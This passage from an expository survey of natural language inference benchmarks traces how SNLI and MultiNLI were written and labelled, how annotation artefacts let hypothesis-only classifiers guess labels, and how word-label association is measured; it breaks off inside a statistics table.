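# Natural language inference benchmarks: annotation artefacts, lexical entailment and monotonicity

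## What natural language inference asks and why it became a test of understanding

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise, which the reader takes as true. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely false, and neutral if it might be either. NLI problem sets go back to the 1990s, and from about 2015 the task was one of the main tests of whether neural networks could handle meaning.

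The example below comes from *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). It was part of the instructions for the people who wrote hypotheses for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). The premise is the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There are animals outdoors. | Entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors |
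| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | Neutral | The caption leaves the dogs' age and the stick open |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | Contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time |

The order of the sentences matters. If "There are animals outdoors" is the premise, the hypothesis "Two dogs are running through a field" is neutral, since the animals could be cows.

### Strict entailment and what people would infer

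"Definitely true" has a strict reading and an everyday one. On the strict reading, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world where the premise is true. It contradicts the hypothesis if the hypothesis is false in all of those worlds, and the pair is neutral if the hypothesis is true in some of them and false in others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives this definition of entailment and distinguishes it from entailment in formal logic, where the meanings of all non-logical words can vary. In formal logic, "Two dogs are running" does not entail "Two animals are running", because "animals" could mean "teapots". The possible-worlds definition keeps the usual meanings of "dogs" and "animals", so the first sentence entails the second.

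Most NLI datasets use a looser standard than strict logical entailment. The first Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge, a competition described in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005), counted an inference as valid if people would typically draw it. One of its texts described a shootout in May 1993 that killed a Mexican cardinal, and the hypothesis was that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers marked this as true, though they conceded that he might in theory have been badly wounded and died some months later. For the seventh round, *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* defines entailment as holding when a person reading the text would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true".

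Linguists objected early. In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) examined the challenge's development items and found some that looked like plain errors. One item marked it as true that a green card is now difficult to receive, given the premise that green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain, although something can become harder and still be easy. They also found the organisers inconsistent about background knowledge. The organisers relied on the knowledge that BSE stands for a particular cattle disease in one item, but disallowed the knowledge that "Teen Spirit" is short for the title of a Nirvana song in another. A sentence can also suggest something without entailing it. "Some soldiers were killed" normally suggests that not all were, yet a speaker can go on to say that all of them are dead. Zaenen and colleagues would have counted such suggestions as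 inferences when a sentence stands alone, which a strict definition forbids.

A model whose answer differs from the gold label (the one the dataset treats as correct) has not necessarily made a logical mistake. Researchers who want to test logic tend to use a stricter definition of inference. *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (2013) accepts only inferences that a strictly literal reading supports, and *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts its purely logical standard with the common-sense standard usual in NLI.

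### The datasets before SNLI

The FraCaS problems are a small, carefully constructed set from a project in the mid-1990s. MacCartney's *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set* lists 346, of which 80 concern quantifiers (words such as "every", "some" and "no") and the rest concern such matters as plurals, tense and comparatives. Two of the problems show how fine the distinctions are. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails "Some delegates finished the survey". "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail "No delegate finished the report", because a delegate may have finished it late.

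The RTE challenges moved to real text, mostly news. For the first one, annotators collected pairs that reflected the needs of applications such as question answering, and the organisers threw out about a third as disputed or doubtful. That left 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, each labelled true or false. Sixteen groups entered systems, and most scored between 50% and 60%, where always answering "true" would score 50%. A program that measured only how many words the two sentences shared scored 56.8%, about the same as several entries that used logical provers.

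*SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) describes another competition, which used a larger dataset, SICK, of about 10,000 pairs. SICK's makers took descriptions of images and videos and edited them in set ways. For example, "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" became both "A sea turtle is not hunting for fish" and "A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea". The best system labelled 84.6% of the test pairs correctly, but one team reported that it could detect 86.4% of the contradictions just by checking for negative words. This check is a shortcut, a rule that works on most items in a benchmark without being valid inference. Marelli and colleagues warned that it would have failed if they had edited the sentences a little differently.

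All these sets were too small for training neural networks. A network starts without any rule for the task and has to learn a very large number of parameters from examples. With a few hundred pairs, or even the roughly 5,000 that SICK offered for training, most words appear too rarely for a model to learn what follows from them. Bowman and colleagues gave the small size of existing sets as a main reason for building SNLI, which has about 570,000 pairs. Its successor MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs, extended the method beyond the photo captions used in SNLI.

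### Why success seemed to require understanding

The case for NLI as a test of understanding is older than the large datasets. In *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding*, Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues (2003) gave the example of two reports about a suicide bombing in Najaf, one that no civilians were killed and one that two civilians died. Anyone who misses the contradiction has not understood the sentences, so detecting entailment and contradiction is necessary for understanding. They added that it is not sufficient, because understanding a text also means being able to relate it to the world, and NLI directly measures only how texts relate to each other.

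In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, which introduced MultiNLI, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) also argued for NLI as a test of understanding, by comparing it with translation and question answering. Those tasks depend on meaning too, but a system that does them must solve other hard problems at the same time, so its score is difficult to interpret. NLI removes those problems and leaves the meaning of the sentences, including quantifiers, tense, belief, ambiguity and the relations between words.

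Others went further. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, quote Goldberg's view that solving NLI perfectly would entail "human level understanding of language". That claim is limited to perfect performance. The underlying argument is that whoever understands language will get the items right. Treating a benchmark score as evidence of understanding reverses that inference, which is valid only if there is no other way to get the items right. Condoravdi and colleagues had seen this danger. Curing measles clears up the spots, they wrote, but clearing spots is a poor measure of a cure if bleach or make-up also works.

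Knowledge of how words relate is the simplest to isolate of the abilities that NLI requires. "Animal" is a hypernym of "dog", a more general word for the same thing, and "dog" is a hyponym of "animal". One word lexically entails another when the second applies to everything the first applies to, as with "dog" and "animal" or, in an example from Zaenen and colleagues, "murder" and "kill". If Bill murdered John, then Bill killed John. Adding "not" reverses the inference, so "Bill didn't kill John" entails "Bill didn't murder John". But "Bill didn't murder John" doesn't entail "Bill didn't kill John", because Bill may have killed John by accident.

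### Training, testing and the majority baseline

An NLI classifier is a program that takes a premise and a hypothesis and outputs one of the labels. To train it, researchers give it pairs with their gold labels and repeatedly adjust its internal values so that its answers agree with the labels more often. They then measure its accuracy, the share of correct answers, on pairs that they held back from training. Using held-back pairs is essential because a classifier can be much more accurate on the pairs it was trained on. Bowman and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as individual words and word pairs, and it labelled 99.7% of its training data correctly but only 78.2% of the test data.

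In SNLI no caption occurs in both the training and the test set, so a model cannot do well on the test just by memorising training captions. But held-out data does not guard against regularities that run through the whole dataset. Both sets come from the same caption collection and the same writing task, so if the writers had a habit that goes with one label, it appears in both, and a model that learns it will gain accuracy on the test too.

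A score also has to be compared with a baseline, usually the majority baseline, which is the accuracy that comes from giving the most frequent label every time. It is 34.3% on SNLI and about 36% on MultiNLI, whose writers produced a hypothesis for each of the three labels. On SICK, where most pairs are neutral, it is 56.7%. An accuracy of 60% is therefore about 26 points above the baseline on SNLI but only about 3 points above it on SICK. Merging labels also changes the baseline, which rose to 66% on SNLI when Bowman and colleagues combined neutral and contradiction into "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues questioned whether the majority baseline is much of a guide to difficulty, since it depends only on how often each label occurs, and a model can beat it without comparing the two sentences.

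### Fine-tuning BERT and prompting a language model

After 2018 hardly anyone trained an NLI model from nothing. BERT, which Google released that year, had already learned to fill in missing words in a large body of ordinary text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a particular task: researchers add a small output layer with one score for each label, and adjust the whole network on hundreds of thousands of labelled NLI pairs. The two sizes of BERT reached 84.6% and 86.7% on MultiNLI in this way, according to the survey of earlier results by Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*

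Prompting requires no further training of the network. The researcher describes the task in words to a large language model, perhaps with a few solved examples, and takes the label the model gives the highest probability. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models of that time, none yet trained to follow instructions, on five NLI benchmarks. Without examples, the models did poorly on all but one benchmark. A single solved example improved their results markedly, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. By then, researchers had largely stopped using NLI to compare new models. Madaan and colleagues found that, among the major language models, only GPT-3 had an NLI score in its release paper.

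Scores from fine-tuning and prompting can mislead in different ways. A fine-tuned model has trained on many items by the same writers as the test, so a high score may partly reflect their habits. A prompted model has had no such training, unless the benchmark was in the text it learned from, and a low score may only mean that the prompt did not convey what "neutral" covers. Dikaios and colleagues found that when a prompt contains one solved example, the label of that example changes the accuracy of most models.

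### Three senses of "the model has learned inference"

The claim that a model has learned inference can mean, first, that it is accurate on new data of the kind it trained on. In that sense, neural networks learned inference some time ago. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models perform at about human level on held-out items from the same corpus, but still well below people on inference that draws on word meaning and world knowledge across many fields. Even a change of corpus can sharply reduce accuracy. When Williams and colleagues tested ESIM, then a leading network, on SNLI, it scored 86.7% after training on SNLI but 60.7% after training on MultiNLI.

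A stronger claim is that the model answers correctly where shortcuts give the wrong answer. Researchers test this with challenge sets, which deliberately differ from the training data and isolate one ability or expose one shortcut. A recent case shows how much the two claims can differ. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on SNLI, with graphs of the sentences' content as input, and raised its accuracy there from chance to 89.7%. On the three parts of Adversarial NLI, whose writers looked for items that would fool existing models, the same model scored 28.5%, 33.0% and 32.8%, no better than guessing among three labels. Further training on the adversarial items raised these scores to between 45% and 58% but lowered the SNLI score by about eleven points. The model's skill on SNLI did not carry over to the adversarial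 set, but because that set is harder in several ways at once, we can't tell from these scores which shortcut was responsible.

In the most demanding sense, a model understands an inference only if its internal computation applies the rule that makes the inference valid. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) gives the example that "X is more Y than Z" entails "Z is less Y than X", whatever X, Y and Z are. A model that had this rule could apply it to endless new sentences. Correct answers are evidence that a model has such a rule but do not prove it, because the model might pass a challenge set through a shortcut that the set's makers did not foresee. Wrong answers do not prove that the rule is missing, either. Condoravdi and colleagues point out that someone who does not know that belladonna and deadly nightshade are the same plant will fail to see that an instruction to uproot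 one entails an instruction to uproot the other, and that this failure comes from a lack of botanical knowledge.

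## How SNLI and MultiNLI were written, labelled and checked

Every SNLI premise is a photo caption. Bowman and colleagues took nearly all of them from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Paid online crowdworkers had written these captions for an earlier project, describing what was in each picture. Photographers tend to write captions like "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula", from which a reader can infer little about the scene.

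### Three new captions for each old one

Bowman and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write the hypotheses. They showed each worker a caption without its photograph, so that the text alone would determine the label. The worker then wrote three new captions: one that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Workers could use only the original caption and what they knew about the world. The instructions illustrated each request with the example of two dogs running through a field.

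A linked page of frequently asked questions, which grew as the work went on, contained advice on length and complexity and a warning against tricks such as reusing one sentence for many captions, which a few workers had tried. There was no minimum length, and workers could write a phrase instead of a full sentence. About 2,500 workers contributed, producing 570,152 pairs. Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and another 10,000 as a development set, which researchers use to compare versions of a model before the final test.

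The workers wrote short sentences. Premises average 14.1 words and hypotheses 8.3. Many hypotheses have around seven words, which is about the minimum needed to determine the label. The subject matter is also narrow. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* describes SNLI's premises as captions of one visible event, with few names and almost nothing about time or possibility.

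### The boat in the Pacific and the boat in the Atlantic

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they are about the same thing, which linguists call coreference. Bowman and colleagues give the example of "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". These contradict each other if they report the same sinking, but are neutral if there may have been two. People and places raise the same difficulty. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" if the city is New York, but not if it could be another city.

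A dataset needs one policy on whether annotators should assume that two sentences describe the same event, and both obvious policies have odd results. If annotators never assume it, they will find contradictions only between sweeping general claims, since almost any two particular events could both have happened. If they always assume it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because the two sentences can't describe the same event.

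Bowman and colleagues dealt with the problem by having both sentences describe one photograph. Given "A dog is lying in the grass", a worker can assume that the dog is the most prominent thing in the picture, and probably the only dog, and write a false caption about that dog. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) notes that the older RTE datasets made no such assumption and would have counted such pairs as neutral.

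In SNLI, "contradiction" means only that two sentences could not both describe the same photograph. In one item, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, which is right if both sentences are captions of one photograph. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* that the pair would probably be neutral without that assumption.

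Models trained on SNLI seem to learn this convention along with the task. When Bowman and colleagues trained a neural network on SNLI and tested it on SICK, it scored 46.7%, below SICK's majority baseline. It labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. They suspected the cause was small differences in how the two projects presented the labelling task.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect on 1,143 pairs, each consisting of a claim and a sentence retrieved from Wikipedia, which was often about something else. They judged 905 of the pairs neutral. T5, a language model, recognised only 22% of these when fine-tuned on SNLI alone, and only 8% of the pairs it labelled as contradictions were contradictions. After training on MultiNLI alone, the figures were 42% and 11%. Such models fail less often than this in ordinary use, because the pairs were drawn from those that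 another NLI model had labelled as entailment or contradiction. The results still support the explanation, as does a further experiment. Chen and colleagues trained T5 on five datasets together, then trained it again without the entailments and contradictions whose two sentences had few words in common, since these were the most likely to depend on the shared-scene assumption. The share of neutral pairs it recognised rose from 54% to 69%.

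Even within NLI datasets, the policy leaves some cases unresolved. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) discusses an item in which one sentence says that Nur Jahan's father was Mughal prime minister and the other says that her husband was. The sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same prime minister, but both men might have held the office at different times. Some later projects wrote more detailed rules. The guidelines for *WANLI* (2022), another NLI dataset, specified when annotators could assume that two expressions referred to the same thing. They also covered cases such as conditionals ("If X, then Y" is neutral about both X and Y).

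On the strict possible-worlds definition, a premise that cannot be true entails every hypothesis, because there is no world where the premise holds and the hypothesis fails. SNLI should contain no such premises, since they describe photographed scenes, which must be possible. Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Reverse-engineering NLI*, asked whether models trained on SNLI therefore learn a modified definition, on which entailment and contradiction both require a possible premise. If A contradicts B, then B always contradicts A on the strict definition, but only if B is possible on the modified one.

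Blanck and colleagues swapped the sentences in 3,023 pairs that a model had correctly labelled as contradictions. The model labelled 79.5% of the swapped pairs contradictions and 20.1% neutral. From this and similar tests, they concluded that the model's answers fit the modified definition better. The swapping test is weak evidence for that, because most false captions describe possible scenes, like pets sitting on a couch, and for these both definitions predict a contradiction. Blanck and colleagues also examined 50 of the pairs that had become neutral. In half of them, the new premise had a phrase like "the man" and the new hypothesis "a man", which makes it less clear that the sentences are about the same man. Some of the model's "neutral" answers may therefore reflect uncertainty about coreference more than the definition it learned.

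### Five labels and a majority vote

Bowman and colleagues then had other workers check about 10% of the pairs, roughly 57,000, including all of the development and test sets. Four workers labelled each of these pairs, so each had five labels, counting the one from the worker who wrote it. If at least three of the five agreed, that label became the gold label. In an early batch, some workers had guessed at random, so Bowman and colleagues deleted those answers and restricted the job to about 30 people they trusted.

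In one of the harder cases, the premise is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". Three annotators chose neutral, one entailment and one contradiction, so the gold label is neutral. All five annotators agreed on 58.3% of pairs, and only 2.0% had no majority. The pairs with no majority are published without a gold label, and researchers normally leave them out. In another 6.8%, the majority chose a different label from the pair's author.

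Most training pairs were not checked this way, so each has the label its author was writing for. If these pairs resemble the checked ones, about one in eleven has a label that a majority of annotators would not confirm.

Percentages of agreement flatter a dataset somewhat, because annotators who guess will sometimes agree. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two annotators agree on an item, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how common each label is. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For SNLI as a whole, it is 0.70. The three labels are almost equally common, so Pₑ is about one third, and a kappa of 0.70 means that two annotators agree on about 80% of items.

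Annotators agree most on contradiction (kappa 0.77), less on entailment (0.72) and least on neutral (0.60). Neutral is probably the hardest to agree on because a very likely hypothesis can pass for an entailment and a very unlikely one for a contradiction. Bowman and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to the limits of crowdsourcing and partly to real uncertainty about what follows from what. Later researchers studied that uncertainty with many more annotators. *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) describes ChaosNLI as having 100 labels for each of a selection of items.

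### What MultiNLI changed and what it kept

By 2017 the best models were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI. Williams and colleagues thought this was partly because the captions seldom require reasoning about time, belief or possibility. Modal verbs such as "can" and "should" occur in fewer than 1% of SNLI's development pairs but in 28% of MultiNLI's. Belief verbs such as "know" and "think" occur in under 1% of SNLI's pairs and 19% of MultiNLI's, and negation occurs in 5% and 31%.

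MultiNLI's premises come from ten genres of American English. Five of them appear in the training set: fiction, government documents, articles from *Slate* magazine, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five appear only in the development and test sets: the official report on the September 11 attacks, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press, and *Verbatim*, a magazine about language. Williams and colleagues could therefore test a model both on the genres it was trained on (the matched test) and on the other five (the mismatched test).

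MultiNLI collected hypotheses in the same way as SNLI. A worker read one line of text and wrote a sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event in it, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. Williams and colleagues wrote five versions of the prompt, each with its own examples. One was used for all the written non-fiction except the September 11 report, which had its own version because its content could be emotional. Another was used for both kinds of conversation, and fiction and letters had one each. The 387 workers were an organised group hired through a different platform from SNLI's. During validation, they could earn a one-dollar bonus for matching labels that the researchers had assigned to 1% of the items.

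| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Premises | Photo captions | Ten genres of speech and writing |
| All pairs | 570,152 | About 433,000 |
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
| Workers | About 2,500 | 387 |
| Average premise length in words | 14.1 | 22.3 |
| Pairs with all five labels the same | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual labels that match the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Gold label the same as the author's | 91.2% | 92.6% |
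| Pairs without a gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

MultiNLI's premises, such as lines from government reports, have no photographs to fix what they are about, so Williams and colleagues expected coreference to become a serious problem again. To their surprise, some trial and error with the prompts was enough to bring agreement almost exactly to SNLI's level. People seem to assume that the premise and hypothesis share a situation even without a photograph. One item has the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The sentences bear on each other only if both come from the same speaker, and the annotators evidently assumed that they did, because one chose entailment and the majority chose neutral.

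The high agreement may be partly due to the particular workers. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, closely followed the MultiNLI procedure with Mechanical Turk workers, using news and Wikipedia sentences as premises. Individual labels matched the gold label 78.7% and 76.4% of the time, at least ten points less than in MultiNLI, and between 10% and 13% of pairs had no majority label. Vania and colleagues thought the different pool of workers was the likely reason.

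### The first scores

The earliest neural networks tested on SNLI did about as well as the word-based classifier that Bowman and colleagues trained, which scored 78.2%. Their best network scored 77.6%. It was an LSTM, which processes a sentence word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers. Adding up the numbers that represent each word gave 75.3%, although this ignores word order. Every model they tried wrongly classified "A man bit a dog" as entailed by a sentence about a man in padded arm protection being bitten by a German shepherd.

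By the time of MultiNLI, the strongest models compared the two sentences directly. One of them, ESIM, matches each word in one sentence with related words in the other before predicting a label. Williams and colleagues tested it alongside two simpler models that process the sentences separately.

| Model | Trained and tested on SNLI | Trained on MultiNLI, matched test | Trained on MultiNLI, mismatched test | Trained on MultiNLI, tested on SNLI |
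| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of word representations | 80.6% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 51.5% |
| LSTM reading in both directions | 81.5% | 66.9% | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| ESIM | 86.7% | 72.3% | 72.1% | 60.7% |

All three models scored about 15 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI. Since people agreed on the labels equally well in both, Williams and colleagues concluded that MultiNLI was harder for models and left much more room for improvement.

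The matched and mismatched scores are oddly close, given how badly the same models did on SNLI. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition that showed the same pattern. Five teams entered models that had to condense each sentence separately, without matching words between them. The best single model scored 74.5% on the matched test and 73.5% on the mismatched one, and no entry did dramatically worse on the unfamiliar genres. Nangia and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had learned representations of meaning that depended little on the style of text.

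Models may also score similarly on the matched and mismatched tests because they have learned the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. The mismatched test draws its premises from different sources, but the same group of workers wrote the hypotheses for both tests, in response to the same three requests. SNLI differs in its premises, its workers and the wording of its instructions, so any of these could have caused the drop to 60.7%. Including some SNLI data in training raised ESIM's SNLI score to 79.7% and left its MultiNLI scores almost unchanged. A single model can therefore handle both datasets, but this result doesn't show whether the model learned from the extra data about captions or about the people who wrote the hypotheses.

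### The label came before the sentence

For both datasets, each worker had to invent a sentence to fit each of the three labels, and this mattered more than any other feature for the datasets' later history. Poliak and colleagues call such data elicited, in contrast to judged data, where the two sentences are paired before anyone labels them. To make SciTail, for example, its creators turned school science questions and their answers into statements, paired these automatically with sentences from science texts, and had workers label the pairs. Poliak and colleagues also distinguish recast data, which a program converts from datasets made for other tasks.

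In elicited data, the writer knows the label while choosing the words. If people have favourite ways of making a sentence false, those will appear mostly in contradictions, and researchers later traced some of these habits to the example about the dogs. Validation does not catch this, because validators check whether the label is correct, and a correctly labelled hypothesis can still be very typical of its label. In judged data, the sentences are written before they are labelled, so knowledge of the label cannot influence the wording. Other regularities can still get in, as negative words did in SICK through its editing rules.

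Eliciting hypotheses from annotators is practical because it produces the three labels in equal numbers and requires only a supply of premises. Anyone pairing existing sentences must first search for promising matches, since two sentences taken at random are usually unrelated.

Vania and colleagues compared two methods on equal budgets. In one, workers wrote hypotheses as for MultiNLI. In the other, they labelled pairs that a program had assembled, either by searching news or Wikipedia for similar sentences or by translating Wikipedia sentences from other languages that roughly matched an English one. A written hypothesis cost 30 or 40 cents and a label for a ready-made pair cost 15 to 17.5 cents, so the same money bought about twice as many ready-made pairs.

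The ready-made pairs had fewer words that gave away the label, but the word overlap between premise and hypothesis was a much better clue to the label than in the written pairs. In the news pairs found by similarity search, premise and hypothesis shared 46.6% of their words when the label was entailment and only about 22% otherwise. In the written news pairs, the figures were 23.5% and about 18%.

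The ready-made pairs were also less useful for training. Vania and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on each dataset and averaged its accuracy over nine NLI test sets. With news as the source text, the average was 56.6% for written hypotheses and 52.8% for similarity search. With Wikipedia, it was 53.6% for written hypotheses, 53.8% for similarity search and 48.7% for translation. The difference was clearer when RoBERTa was then trained on five other language tasks. Compared with no NLI training, the written data changed its average score on those tasks by at most half a point, while the ready-made pairs lowered it by between 3.7 and 5.3 points.

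In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) changed what workers saw when writing new sentences. They tried whole paragraphs as premises, a sentence to edit instead of an empty box, and a second premise that the new sentence must not fit. All of these weakened the link between particular words and labels. But RoBERTa averaged 72.2 on eight other language tasks after training on data from the original procedure, compared with 69.2 to 70.3 for the variants and 67.3 without NLI training. The researchers concluded that annotation artefacts, patterns in how people write the items that reveal the labels, were worth tolerating to get good training data, but that the modified procedures might be better for test data.

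## How much the hypothesis alone gives away

If the people who wrote SNLI and MultiNLI wrote differently depending on the label, a program should be able to guess many of the labels from the hypotheses alone. Three groups tested this independently in 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText, a simple text classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a sentence. They trained it on the hypotheses and labels of each training set, without the premises, and tested it on the hypotheses of the test set.

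A classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and so could not compare it with the premise, labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with a majority baseline of 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched test and 52.3% on the mismatched one, against baselines of about 35%. Two other hypothesis-only classifiers gave similar results.

### Ten datasets without their premises

Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. They trained InferSent, a neural network then competitive with the best systems on SNLI, to classify the hypothesis by itself. This made it a hypothesis-only model, meaning a classifier trained and tested without premises.

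| Dataset | How its makers got the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only model | Majority baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI | Elicited | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (matched development set) | Elicited | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR (properties of participants in events) | Recast | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail (school science) | Judged | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI (common sense) | Judged | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ (paraphrases) | Recast | 61.1% | 57.5% |
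| Add-one RTE (added adjectives) | Judged | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Judged | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE (four captions as premise) | Judged | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| DPR (pronouns) | Recast | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets. Its largest gain was 35 points on SNLI, followed by 21 on SPR and 20 on MultiNLI.

The hypothesis can give away the label for different reasons in different datasets. SPR's hypotheses attribute properties to people and things, and the model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what the nouns mean can do that without a premise. In FN+, a program had replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements left ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues inspected samples of the model's correct answers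 and found that 88% of the hypotheses labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those labelled as not entailed.

A high hypothesis-only score shows that the hypotheses carry information about the labels, but not what kind. It could be knowledge of the world, as in SPR, or bad grammar, as in FN+. In SNLI and MultiNLI, most of it seems to come from how the annotators wrote the hypotheses.

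### How annotators wrote for each label

Gururangan and colleagues give an SNLI example that shows three common habits. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Label | Hypothesis | Habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the description vaguer |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
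| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Add a negation |

Writers of entailments tended to replace specific words with general ones, so "dog" became "animal", "guitar" became "instrument" and "beach" became "outdoors". They also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and "man" or "woman" with "person". Writers of neutral hypotheses added something plausible that the caption left open, such as an adjective ("tall" or "sad"), a superlative ("favorite"), or a clause giving a cause or purpose.

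For contradictions, many writers used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Others wrote that someone was asleep, which rules out almost any activity a caption might describe. Poliak and colleagues noticed that "sleeping", "asleep" and "sleeps" were three of the ten words most strongly associated with contradiction. "Cat" also signals contradiction, probably because so many of the original photographs show dogs.

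The length of a hypothesis is also a cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, counting punctuation marks as words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that many workers wrote entailments by deleting words from the caption, whereas a neutral hypothesis needs something added. Length predicts the label less well in MultiNLI.

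Some of these habits may go back to the instructions. The example about the two dogs had "There are animals outdoors" as its entailment, and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly tied to entailment in the finished dataset. The neutral example added a purpose, "to catch a stick". The contradiction put the pets on a couch, and *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024) found that 81% of the 477 uses of "couch" in a large sample of SNLI were in contradictions. The match is suggestive, but "animal" and "outdoors" are also natural words for generalising about photographs of dogs in fields. Separating the two explanations would require giving different groups of workers different examples.

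No single word accounts for much of the 67%. Each of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction in SNLI appears in at most 3.2% of contradictions. The classifier does well by combining many weak or rare cues, including phrases. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) collected patterns of up to three words from the training data. Hypotheses containing "in this picture" were entailments 96.4% of the time, and those containing "dog", any one word, then "sleeping" were contradictions 97.5% of the time. A classifier using only such patterns scored 64.4% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one using only single words.

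### Measuring how much a word reveals

The simplest measure is the share of a word's uses that go with a label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

Poliak and colleagues counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping" in SNLI hypotheses, about 95 of them (a score of 0.88) in hypotheses labelled contradiction.

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

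PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a word and a label is the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label). Each SNLI label makes up about a third of the data, so the PMI of "sleeping" and contradiction is log(0.88 / 0.333), or 0.97 with natural logarithms. A word with no connection to the label would have a PMI of 0, and one that occurred only with that label would have a PMI of 1.10.

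Both measures go wrong with rare words. "Opposing" occurs five times in the same counts, always in entailments, so its PMI is 1.10 and it ranks above "sleeping". But five out of five could easily be luck, given how many words the dataset contains. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to every count before calculating. Applied to these small counts, the correction turns five out of five into 105 out of 305, and the PMI of "opposing" falls to 0.03. "Sleeping" falls to 0.36. (They used the full training set, where the counts are much larger and the correction matters less for common words.)

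Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced the correction with a statistical test. It asks whether a word's share for a label is further from one third than chance would explain:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed p(label | word), p₀ is one third, and n is the number of times the word occurs. They tested about 28,000 words, so they set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. The table gives all the measures for the two words above and for an imaginary common word.

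| Word and label | Uses | p(label given word) | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sleeping", contradiction | 108 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 12 |
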